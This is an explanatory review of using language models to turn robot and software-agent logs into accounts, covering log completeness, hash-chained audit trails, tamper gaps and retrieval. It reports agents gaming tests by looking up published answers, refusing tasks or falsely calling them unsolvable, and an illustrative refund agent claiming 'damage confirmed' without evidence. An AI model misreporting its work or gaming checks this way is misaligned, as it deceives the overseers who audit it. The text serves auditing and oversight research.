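# Explaining autonomous agents from their logs with large language models

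## Agents, logs and the case for explaining them with language models

An autonomous agent is a robot or software system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a robot that finds its own way round a hospital and a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer. Most agents keep a log, a time-ordered record of their events, and engineers usually check it first when an agent does something unexpected. Logs are long and technical, and few people can read them. In recent years researchers have therefore begun to give logs to large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) and ask for an explanation in ordinary words. These explanations often read well, but it is a separate and harder question whether anyone should be held accountable for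 an agent's actions on the basis of one.

Robots and software agents work differently inside. A mobile robot typically runs many small programs at the same time. For example, one estimates the robot's position, another plans a path, and a third turns the path into wheel speeds. In ROS 2, the current version of the most common software framework for robots, these programs exchange messages over named channels called topics, and a recorder can save the messages to a file.

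Today's software agents are language models with tools. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* describes agents as models that a surrounding program calls over many turns, with access to tools and a stored state. The program sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web search or a payment function. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many designs also prompt the model to write out its reasoning before each action, and the log includes this reasoning too.

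### What a log looks like

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, defines agent logs as semi-structured records of execution. The structured fields give the type of each event, the name of the model and the larger step each call belongs to. Other fields hold free text that differs from run to run, such as a user's question, a retrieved document or a message from the model. Depending on the system, a log may also include timestamps, costs, written reasoning and the agent's permissions.

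A trace, which some researchers call a "transcript", is the log of one run, with its inputs, actions, tool results and any written reasoning. In the invented trace below, a customer has asked an online shop's agent to refund order 5512 if it arrived damaged.

| Line | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User request | Refund order 5512 if it arrived damaged. |
| 2 | Tool call: look up order 5512 | Result: delivered, no damage report |
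| 3 | Tool call: search mail for order 5512 | Result: timeout |
| 4 | Written reasoning | "The order arrived damaged" |
| 5 | Tool call: issue refund | 80 euros, order 5512 |
| 6 | Final report to user | "Damage confirmed, refund issued" |

Neither tool result in the six lines shows any damage. The order record contains no damage report, and the mail search timed out and returned nothing. The parcel may still have arrived damaged, but a manager who saw only line 6 would have no reason to question whether the agent had evidence of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the agent had good grounds for its tool calls. If the customer later sent in a photograph of a crushed box, the refund would turn out to be right, but it would still be unclear how the agent reached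 that decision.

Robot logs are much harder to read. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a raw message from a navigating robot that consists of a goal identifier made up of sixteen numbers, a timestamp and the entry "status=2". The message means that the robot is on its way to its first destination. A roboticist can work this out or look it up, but a nurse who wants to know why the robot has stopped in a doorway cannot.

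### Why people cannot read them all

The refund trace is unrealistic mainly because it is so short. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues recorded a commercial robot moving through a simulated hospital. Summing the average rates of the recorded topics gives about 580 messages a second. Two thirds of these were coordinate transforms, which relate the position of one part of the robot to another. Camera images took up about 26 megabytes a second. Messages about the status of the navigation goal, which a bystander would most want to hear about, arrived roughly once every 36 seconds. At those rates, ten minutes of driving would produce nearly 350,000 messages, of which about seventeen would be about the navigation goal's status.

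Software agents produce less data but far more prose. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine sets of test tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They collected over 2.5 billion tokens of language-model calls (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 115,000 tokens per run. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly six hours to read a single run and about sixty working years to read them all. The actual amount of reading is probably smaller, because agent programs usually resend the earlier conversation with each call and the total may count the same text many times, but it would still be far too much for any team of readers.

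Testers often need to read the transcripts because the outcome of a run doesn't give them enough information. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The usual summary of such a test is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which doesn't show why the other attempts failed. The Institute's staff found from the transcripts that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and that another had set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Neither kind of failure shows that the agent lacked the skill. Several agents gave up on hard exercises, and in around 30% of their messages they declared that the task could not be solved with the information provided.

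Successes can mislead in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, Transluce's tool for searching transcripts with a language model, on the logs of four of their nine task sets. Some agents had searched the website Hugging Face for the published answers instead of solving the problem. Others, booking flights for imaginary customers, had charged the wrong credit card. The logs also showed that a fault in the researchers' own set-up had given one agent leaked test data, so they had to throw out its results after paying for the runs.

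### Why a language model seems suited to the job

Language models are attractive for explaining agents partly because logs mix different kinds of material. A conventional program can count error codes and match fixed patterns, but it can do little with a customer's complaint or a paragraph of written reasoning. A language model can process both the codes and the prose, and nobody has to write a separate rule for each new kind of entry. For robots, software must first condense the data and put it into words before a language model can use it. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns a robot's sensor data and internal records into a running narrative, and identifies the obstacles as the variety of the data, its volume, and the different rates at which the sensors produce it.

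*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) calls language a natural medium for explanation, especially for people without technical training, who need not learn a programming language or a set of commands to understand it. The survey also points to the value of dialogue. A person talking to a language model can ask why the robot turned left at the second door, and ask again if the answer makes no sense, whereas a printed incident summary answers only the questions its writer thought of. The earliest studies of language models on robot logs used this question-and-answer format to explain a recorded run.

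There is a little evidence that such explanations help. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked twenty people, half of them software developers, to diagnose failed runs of a programming agent. With only the raw trace, the developers took 8.4 minutes on average and identified the root cause 42% of the time, while the non-developers took 12.8 minutes and identified it 18% of the time. When participants also had an explanation from a general-purpose language model of their choice, accuracy rose to 68% for developers and 52% for non-developers, and both groups finished sooner. With Joshi's own system, which sorts each failure into a fixed set of categories and adds a flow diagram and suggested repairs, accuracy reached 89% and 76%. These figures deserve only modest weight, because each participant saw one failure per condition, a different one each time, and Joshi both built the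 best-performing system and ran the comparison. Still, the traces often ran to hundreds of lines of nested tool calls and error messages, so it would be surprising if a readable explanation had made no difference.

### Accounts, faithful and plausible

The agent and the reader model are easy to confuse, especially when both are language models. The agent is the system that acted. The reader model is a language model that reads the log afterwards and writes an explanation, called an account. In the refund case, the agent wrote lines 4 and 6. A reader model would later read all six lines, having written none of them.

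Suppose the shop's manager asks what happened with order 5512 and receives this account: "The agent checked the order and the customer's mail, confirmed that the parcel had arrived damaged, and refunded 80 euros." The account is brief and clear, and it agrees with the agent's own report. It is also plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing whether or not the log supports it.

Suppose the manager receives a clumsier account: "The agent found order 5512 marked as delivered with no damage report. Its mail search timed out. It then wrote that the order had arrived damaged, refunded 80 euros and told the customer that it had confirmed the damage." This account is faithful because the trace supports everything it states and it omits nothing essential. The shorter account is not faithful, because it presents "confirmed" as a fact, which no line of the trace supports, and leaves out the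 timeout.

Faithfulness in this sense is a relation between an account and a log. A faithful account can still be false, because if the log is wrong, the account repeats the error.

### From explanation to accountability

Many people want such accounts for more than debugging. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal states. According to the paper, investigators would use the recorder to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, which is essential to establishing responsibility. In the proposal, the same data would also let a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) starts from the complaint that investigators cannot reconstruct why present robots made particular decisions, even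 though European law already requires logs of high-risk systems.

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues combined a recorder with a language model. In their design, a "black box" stores a robot's messages and places digital fingerprints of a selection of them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so that later tampering with those messages will show. A language model then answers questions from the stored data. They present the combination as an architecture for both accountability and explainability, which is appealing because it offers people a record they can trust and explanations they can understand.

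Several steps connect those two components to holding someone to account, and a description of the design can easily omit them. The full argument is as follows.

1. The record is complete and unaltered enough to reconstruct what the agent did.
2. A model's account says only what the record supports.
3. The account identifies what caused the outcome.
4. The account gives the agent's reasons.
5. Those who rely on the account can find its errors.

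Therefore the account is enough to hold someone to account.

In the refund case, premise 1 concerns whether lines 1 to 6 cover everything that mattered and whether anyone has edited them since. Premise 2 concerns words such as "confirmed". Premise 3 concerns what caused the agent to refund the 80 euros. The timeout and the sentence on line 4 are both candidates; if the search had worked and found nothing, the agent might have refunded the money anyway. Premise 4 concerns why the agent wrote line 4 and whether that sentence affected what it did next. Premise 5 concerns the manager, who may see the account but never open the log.

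The premises are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. In their survey of agent traces, Wang, Zhang and colleagues stress the difference between what happened in a run, what influenced its outcome and what evidence supports its conclusions. In their example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. An account might therefore list every event correctly and still pick the wrong cause, or find the cause and invent a reason.

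Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain and justify conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. For order 5512, that someone might be the shop that used the agent, the company that built it, or the employee who allowed it to issue refunds without approval, but none of them appears in the log.

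## What a log records and what it leaves out

Premise 1 is that the record is complete and unaltered enough to reconstruct what the agent did. The usual name for this property is traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back through recorded events to the inputs, components and people that contributed to it. In the refund case, the outcome is 80 euros leaving the shop's account. An investigator would trace the payment to the tool call on line 5, then look for the text that went into the model before that call and for the person who gave the agent access to the payment function. The six lines of the log are enough for only part of this investigation.

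### Traceable but unexplained

Definitions of traceability vary in how much they include. Azarang's *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it only as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which studies an agent that can edit files and send messages, defines it as the ability to reconstruct how an action came about from the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory and tool calls. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a much broader definition that covers how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does.

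Kroll's definition of traceability includes explanation, which makes sense for working out what institutions should demand of computer systems. The narrower definition is more useful for testing an argument in which the record and the explanation are separate premises, because it keeps the two separate. Under Kroll's definition, a failure of either would count as a failure of traceability.

If the shop's log were complete, an investigator could trace the 80 euros back to the refund call, the exact text that went into the model, the model version that processed it and the employee who switched on the payment function. The investigator still wouldn't know why the model wrote "The order arrived damaged" after one search result contained no damage report and another was empty.

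### Ten criteria, applied to the refund log

Wang, Sun and colleagues, whose survey supplied the definition of an agent log, compare sixteen logging studies on ten yes-or-no criteria. These cover where in the system the logging happens, what information it captures and how. The table applies the criteria to the refund log, assuming that the program running the agent wrote all six lines.

| Criterion | What counts | Refund log |
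|---|---|---|
| Where: run | Events linked to one run | Yes |
| Where: single call | Each call to a model or tool | Tool calls only |
| Where: communication | Messages between agents or across components | None |
| What: context | Identity and changing state of the agents involved | None |
| What: inputs and results | What went into an operation and what came back | Lines 2 and 3; no result on line 5 |
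| What: metadata | Times, costs, token counts | None |
| What: reasoning | Plans or reasons the agent wrote down | Line 4 |
| What: permissions | The agent's access rights and limits | None |
| How: built in | Code inside the agent's program captures events | Yes |
| How: at the boundary | A component at the edge, such as a gateway, captures traffic | No |

Line 5 records the amount and the order number, but no reply from the payment service. The only evidence that any money moved is on line 6, where the agent reports "refund issued". The agent also reports "Damage confirmed" on that line.

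The blanks in the table are fairly typical. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and context, but less often keep reasoning, permissions and exchanges between agents. They say this is because a logger can record a tool call by observing it, whereas someone has to deliberately attach a permission to the action it covers. Most systems record logs using code inside the agent's program. A few observe from outside, such as AgentSight, which uses probes in the operating system to monitor an agent's model traffic and its effects on the machine. Outside observation captures activity that the agent's program doesn't log, but usually gives less information about what the agent was doing at the time.

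Even a log that scored ten out of ten could lack something essential. For example, it could pass on "inputs and results" by keeping tool inputs but omit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. Suppose the shop's system prompt told the agent to take customers at their word on claims below 100 euros. Line 4 would then look like a clumsy application of shop policy. If the prompt demanded a photograph, the same line would look like a serious error. Nobody can tell from the refund log which case applies.

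None of the ten criteria covers the model version either, although two versions of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Azarang checked the documentation of 47 platforms that deliver software or host models and agents. None recorded, by default, a digital fingerprint of the whole set-up that determines an agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions and tool definitions. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded version numbers, but an operator can make the same name point to a different version. This evidence comes from one researcher reading manuals, so some platforms may record more than their manuals describe. Azarang also describes a real release process in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the process's own checks detected this.

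The third missing item is who authorised refunds. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect. A log that met this minimum could show that the shop's agent asked to issue a refund without showing the amount or the order number.

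Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, because what counts as sufficient depends on the question. The refund log is enough to establish that the agent looked up the order before it paid, but adding timestamps and token counts to every line would not help establish whether it had permission to pay. They also point out that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured during the run. A reader model might guess at the missing system prompt, but the guess would not be part of the record.

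### The robot "ethical black box"

Robot researchers have tried to decide in advance what a record must contain. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) first proposed a flight recorder for robots and argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed the questions the proposal left open: which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect privacy.

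The 2022 draft standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* answers some of these questions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each recorder must hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which the refund log lacks. But the draft requires very little data about the robot's operation beyond times and a checksum. Motor commands, camera frames, sound and the reason for each decision are optional, so a recorder that complies with the draft could still be useless after an accident.

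The draft recorder also has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest records when full. If it had room for 3,600 records and saved one a second, it would hold the last hour. That is long enough if staff report a collision at once, but not if a nurse discovers a medication error the next morning.

Two of the proposal's aims also conflict. According to a footnote in the draft, a robot that answered "why" questions from its own recorder would break the one-way rule, because its control system would have to read the stored data. A separate reader model working on a copy of the data would avoid the problem. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who set out to design and trial the recorder, treat its data as one input to a wider investigation.

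### Screenshots and what happens between them

Some software agents use the same screens as people. They look at an image of a web page, move the pointer and type. They leave an interface record, which may consist of screenshots, clicks, keystrokes and the text on the screen.

Suppose the refund agent works this way, and a recorder takes a screenshot every ten seconds. When the agent presses the refund button, a box appears with the words "No damage report on file. Refund anyway?" The agent clicks "Yes", and the box closes two seconds after it appeared. If the timing is random, the chance that no screenshot shows the box is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The investigator would most likely see the order page, then a page with the refund completed, and wouldn't know there had been a warning. More generally, a recorder that takes a screenshot every T seconds misses an event lasting d seconds with probability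 1 − d/T, if d is less than T.

A recorder can instead take a frame just before and just after each action. This would catch the warning box, because the agent clicked on it, but would miss a message that appeared and faded while the agent was waiting. Screenshots also leave out anything further down the page. Some agents read a page's underlying text as well as its image, so a screenshot may differ from what the model received. The best record for tracing a decision is the exact input to the model.

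A click on "Approve" shows only that someone or something used an account to press a button. Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email goes to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the log of the separate server that issues permissions contains no matching permission. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy despite the confirmation in the chat window. The records still don't show what the person behind the account understood or intended.

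### How a hash chain exposes changes

A complete log is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. The standard protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a slightly different text gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. A hash chain applies the function to each event together with the previous event's hash:

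h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with event i. The first event has no predecessor, so the chain needs an agreed starting value. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "GENESIS" as the starting value and SHA-256, a common hash function, as H. The first three lines of the refund log would then give the values below. The hashes shown are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 hash.

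| Line | Event | Input to H | Original hash | Hash after an edit to line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund order 5512 if it arrived damaged | GENESIS, line 1 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Order lookup: delivered, no damage report | Hash of line 1, line 2 | 7be0 | 19d3 |
| 3 | Mail search: timeout | Hash of line 2, line 3 | c852 | f06a |

If an employee later changes line 2 to "delivered, damage reported" but leaves the stored hashes alone, a checking program computes 19d3 for that line, finds 7be0 in the log, and reports a mismatch. If the employee also replaces line 2's stored hash with 19d3, the mismatch moves to line 3, because that line's stored hash, c852, was computed from 7be0.

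An employee who recomputes every hash from line 2 onwards gets a log that passes the check. This takes a computer almost no time, even for a long log. The chain therefore protects the record only if someone outside the operator's control holds a copy of the latest hash. An auditor who received c852 on the evening of the refund would see f06a at the end of the altered log and know that something had changed. The auditor could also detect a shortened log. If the employee deleted line 3, the first two lines would still form a valid chain, but it would end in 7be0 instead of c852.

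*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses that a log kept entirely within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. The León black box for robots publishes its hashes on a blockchain for this reason. If an operator publishes the hash only once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite events before anyone else has evidence of the original.

Few agent systems have even basic log protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on four levels (unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed) and finds tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the entries, but an operator who holds the key can rewrite the chain and sign it again, so an outside copy of the log is still needed.

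A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the system logs "The order arrived damaged" when the order arrived intact, the chain will still verify. It will also verify if the agent's program never logs an event, because the chain covers only what was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents that use tools, explicitly lists completeness as something the system does not aim for.

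Zhao gives a short proof that no cryptography on the agent's own log can reveal an action missing from it. The proof compares two possible histories of the same day. In the first, the shop's agent made only approved refunds. In the second, it made the same refunds plus an unapproved one, which its program left out of the log. The log, the hashes, the signatures and any copy of the last hash held by an auditor are identical in both histories, so a rule that reads only this material must give the same verdict both times. "Every refund had approval" is wrong in the second history and "some refund lacked approval" is wrong in the first, so the rule can avoid error only by answering that the question is undecidable.

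### Logs written by the agent's own software

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness, the program that surrounds the model, runs its tools and normally writes the log, in working systems. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent's harness, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

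Even when nobody alters a log, the harness that wrote it may have left things out. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs were missing tool calls on 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found such gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness. Of the 365 unaltered logs they compared with this second record, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Most logs were sound, but a reader could not have told which ones from the logs alone.

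The proposed remedy is a second recorder. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so a separate component can record what passes at those two points. Comparing this outside record with the log reveals omissions, which appear only in the outside record, and inventions, which appear only in the log. On the runs with GPT-5.5, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. These results come from programming tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled, where nothing could easily bypass the second recorder. It would be harder for a company to prevent such bypasses if its agents reach the outside world by many routes.

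Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second model gave the same verdict for fifteen of the sixteen, but human annotators did not check this particular finding.

In the refund case, line 5 doesn't show whether 80 euros left the account, but the payment provider's own records would. They could also show a refund that the agent's log had missed. A claim such as "the shop's agent never broke a rule requiring approval" is much easier to refute than to support. One authenticated refund with no matching entry in a complete log of approvals is enough to refute it. To support it, the shop needs independent records that would have caught every violation.

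### Two agents with one credential

A second system's log helps less when it doesn't identify which agent acted. Suppose the shop's refund agent and its late-delivery agent use the same key to log in to the payment provider. The provider records two refunds of 80 euros for order 5512, three minutes apart, but the refund agent's log contains only one. The late-delivery agent may have made the other, the refund agent's program may have failed to log it, or an employee may have used the key by hand.

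In Zhao's constructed case, a firm's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same shared account. Zhao leaves the sender of the fourth email undecided until another record identifies them.

The second refund is not traceable under the definition above, even if every log entry is accurate, because an investigator can follow it back only as far as the key. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) states that tracing backwards works only if no information about origins is lost along the way. Here that information is lost at the moment of payment because the agents share a key, and a longer log on the provider's side would not recover it. The shop could easily have avoided the problem by giving each agent its own key.

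### What fuller logging costs

Storing logs is a serious problem for robots but a minor one for most software agents. The camera images from the simulated hospital robot would fill roughly 94 gigabytes an hour. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long agent run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. But at about four characters a token, 100,000 tokens take up less than half a megabyte. Unless the log also includes screenshots, finding the relevant part is a bigger problem than storing the log.

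Processing time also grows with the number of events. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event. At that rate, recording the refund run's six events would take less than six milliseconds, too little for a customer to notice. The hospital robot produces 580 messages a second, so a recorder that spent a full millisecond on each would use 58% of a processor core. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues accordingly treat computing power and network bandwidth as resources a robot may have to give up for secure logging.

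For software agents, the strongest argument against logging everything is privacy. A complete refund log would contain the results of the mail search, which might include private messages unrelated to the parcel. Keystroke records can contain passwords, and a hospital robot's microphone picks up patients' voices. Encryption helps. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts event contents by default and lets the operator reveal them one event at a time. Another option is to log only a hash of each message and leave the message in the mail system. An auditor can then confirm that a message is the one the agent retrieved, but only while the mail system still has it.

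Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on access and retention. This works well when the shop knows its question beforehand, for example whether a person approved each refund. Accidents are harder, because investigators learn which questions matter only afterwards. Modern aircraft recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, far more than any single investigation is likely to need. A shop could reasonably decide that an 80-euro refund doesn't justify recording that much, and keep the system prompt, the model version, the approval and the payment provider's receipt. Together these take up very little space and would fill the worst gaps in the six lines.

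## How a language model turns logs into prose

Other software usually selects, shortens or rewords an agent's log entries before the reader model receives them, and each of these steps affects what the account can contain. Since 2023, researchers at the University of León in Spain, including Fernández-Becerra, have tried several ways of doing this on navigating robots, beginning with a program that used no language model.

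### Fixed rules and sentences

The first León program could answer two questions. Scheltinga and Pek (2024), in *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, describe how it worked. For "What is the robot's current status?", it compared the identifiers of the current and previous goals and printed "Navigation to a new goal has started" if they differed. For "Why have you changed the path?", it printed "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle" if the robot's distance from the goal had risen above a threshold and an obstacle was close by.

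A program like this takes almost no computation to run and always gives the same answer for the same log. It can't make up an event, because a programmer wrote every sentence in advance, but it can still be wrong. Suppose an operator gives the robot a more distant goal just as it passes a chair. Both conditions hold, so the program wrongly names the chair as the cause. It also can't answer a third question from a nurse.

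Rules work better for agents that store their reasons. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a library of plans, each with a condition for its use. If the shop had built its refund agent this way, the log might contain the belief "order 5512 damaged", the goal "compensate customer" and a plan whose condition was "order damaged". An explanation program would work backwards from the refund to the plan, the goal and the belief, then fill in a template to produce "I refunded order 5512 because I wanted to compensate the customer and believed that the order was damaged." The same entries can produce explanations at different levels of detail. A developer might want the name of the plan and the event that triggered it, while the shop's manager might want only the goal and the belief.

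Such an explanation is right about why the agent chose the plan, because the agent's program chooses plans by checking those conditions. It doesn't show that the belief was true. The agent in the six-line refund log has no list of beliefs. Line 4 looks like a belief, but it is free text from a language model, so a template can't reliably use it.

### The whole log in one prompt

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the log and a question. González-Santamarta, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2023) tried this with three models in *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors*. The researchers sorted ROS 2 logs into categories and asked the models about start-up messages, warnings and the robot's task planning. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did best, but the researchers concluded that the answers were not detailed enough to address "why"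 and "how" questions from everyone who might work with the robot.

Robot recordings were too long for the models of 2023. According to Scheltinga and Pek, the León researchers split the recordings into pieces and gave the model one example of a good answer to imitate. But if a sensor fails in one piece and the robot stops in the next, a model that reads the pieces separately can't connect the two events.

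Those results are out of date because newer models accept far longer inputs. Many could take in a software-agent trace of 115,000 tokens at once, but robot logs are still too large. At 20 tokens a message, the 350,000 messages from ten minutes of driving in the simulated hospital would come to seven million tokens, even without the camera images.

The refund log fits easily into any prompt. The following account is an invented illustration of what direct prompting might produce:

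> A customer reported that order 5512 had arrived damaged. The agent reviewed the order, but a technical problem kept it from searching the customer's mail. To avoid keeping the customer waiting, it accepted the report of damage and refunded 80 euros.

This reads well and mentions the failed search, but the customer never reported any damage. They asked for a refund only if there was some. Nothing in the log concerns waiting time either. The model added a motive to connect the six entries into a story.

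The shop could instead number the lines, instruct the model to give a line number for every statement, and tell it to point out what the log leaves open. This second account is also an invented illustration:

> The user asked for a refund of order 5512 if it had arrived damaged (line 1). The order record listed a delivery but no damage report (line 2). A mail search timed out (line 3). The agent wrote that the order had arrived damaged (line 4), called the refund tool for 80 euros (line 5) and told the user that it had confirmed the damage (line 6). Neither tool result shows damage (lines 2 and 3). The log does not show why the agent wrote that the order had arrived damaged.

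The explanation with line numbers is duller and slightly longer, but the manager can check any sentence in a few seconds. The line numbers are only an aid to checking, since a model could just as easily attach one to a false statement, such as "The customer reported damage (line 1)". Statements about what is missing are harder to check. To confirm that neither tool result shows damage, the manager has to read both, which would be tedious if there were two hundred.

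### Retrieving the relevant lines

When a log is too long for one prompt, software can pick out the parts that seem to bear on the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Autonomy*, applied it to robot logs. In a typical system of this kind, the software cuts the log into chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same to the question and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

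similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the vector for the question and c the vector for a chunk. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The chunks with the highest values go into the prompt along with the question, and the language model writes its answer from them.

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tested their system on a navigation task from the European Robotics League, a competition for social robots, and asked technical users to rate the explanations. They concluded that language models are potentially useful for explaining robots.

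With retrieval, a model can answer questions about long logs by reading only a small part of them each time. But a chunk that resembles the question doesn't always help answer it. Suppose the manager asks, "Why did the agent refund order 5512?", and the software retrieves three lines. Lines 4, 5 and 6 mention damage or a refund, so they are likely to score well. Line 3 shares only the order number with the question. A model that received lines 4 to 6 could write that the agent had confirmed the damage and issued the refund. Both claims would come from real log entries, but the answer would omit the timeout in line 3, which the model never saw.

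Scheltinga and Pek proposed fine-tuning instead, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. They made 75 recordings of a simulated robot and paired each with twelve questions, for 900 examples. GPT-4o wrote the example answers, so its mistakes would become part of the training data. Scheltinga and Pek argue that fine-tuning removes the limits set by prompt length and poor retrieval. It probably cannot remove them entirely, because the trained model still has to read the log of each new run.

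The early results come from one run, in which a robot reached two of three waypoints. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave better-organised answers and referred more clearly to the log messages. A simplified version of the log records that the robot failed to get a plan for the third waypoint, rotated on the spot to recover, and gave up. Planning failed because the waypoint lay inside an obstacle on the robot's map. That information is not in the simplified log, and fine-tuning would not add it.

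A newer approach lets the model search the logs itself. *mcp-ros2-logs*, a tool for ROS 2, has functions that let a model query logs, build timelines, compare runs and look for unusual gaps in logging, according to its developer's announcement. In the developer's example, the USB connection to a laser scanner had dropped. In about ten seconds, the model linked the USB timeout to the missing scans, then to a failed collision checker and an aborted motion plan. One successful example is weak evidence of how often the tool finds the right chain of events. A model that can search repeatedly has a better chance of finding line 3 of the refund log, because it can look up errors separately from refunds. However, this takes more calls, and the model may search differently each time.

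### Adding the camera's view

A robot's log may record an obstacle without identifying it. *Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* (Sobrín-Hidalgo et al., 2024) therefore adds a model that accepts images as well as text. In the León group's software package, explainable_ros, this model describes pictures from the robot's camera and writes the descriptions into the log, where the retrieval software can find them like any other entry.

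The researchers tried this on a simple task in which the robot had to avoid a person. They report that the images helped the system identify the obstacle and made the explanations more accurate. They call the study preliminary, and one task with one obstacle can't show how well the method would work in a crowded corridor.

The method also mixes a vision model's interpretations with the machine's own records. If the vision model mistakes a coat stand for a person, the log will record a person, and even a faithful account of the log will repeat the mistake. If such entries were labelled as image descriptions, an investigator would at least know to look at the picture. The hospital robot's camera produced about 25 images a second. Describing every one would take a lot of computation, so the software has to choose frames and may miss the important one.

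### The León architecture in three scenarios

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built an architecture that joins a tamper-evident black box to a model that generates explanations. It adds a step between recording and retrieval, in which a "log curation" program discards most of the raw data and turns the rest into readable entries. For example, the program describes the status of each goal in words and records the robot's position and speed. It also examines the planned path, and can log a change of route and an obstacle if the gaps between successive points on the path grow and the laser scanner detects something nearby.

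This is close to the rule in the group's first program. When someone asks why the robot changed its route, a hand-written rule may already have supplied the reason, so the language model only has to phrase it well. That is probably one reason questions about route changes were among those the system answered best.

The language model was Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, a small model that could run on the group's own server. The researchers tested the system in the simulated hospital:

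1. The robot visits three waypoints and meets no obstacles.
2. An obstacle blocks the planned route to the second waypoint, and the robot takes a detour.
3. A further obstacle blocks the only door to the first waypoint. The system cancels that goal, and the robot goes on to the other two.

They asked sixteen questions about each scenario and repeated the set six times, which gave 288 answers. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. It also gave scores out of ten for accuracy, helpfulness, conciseness and coherence.

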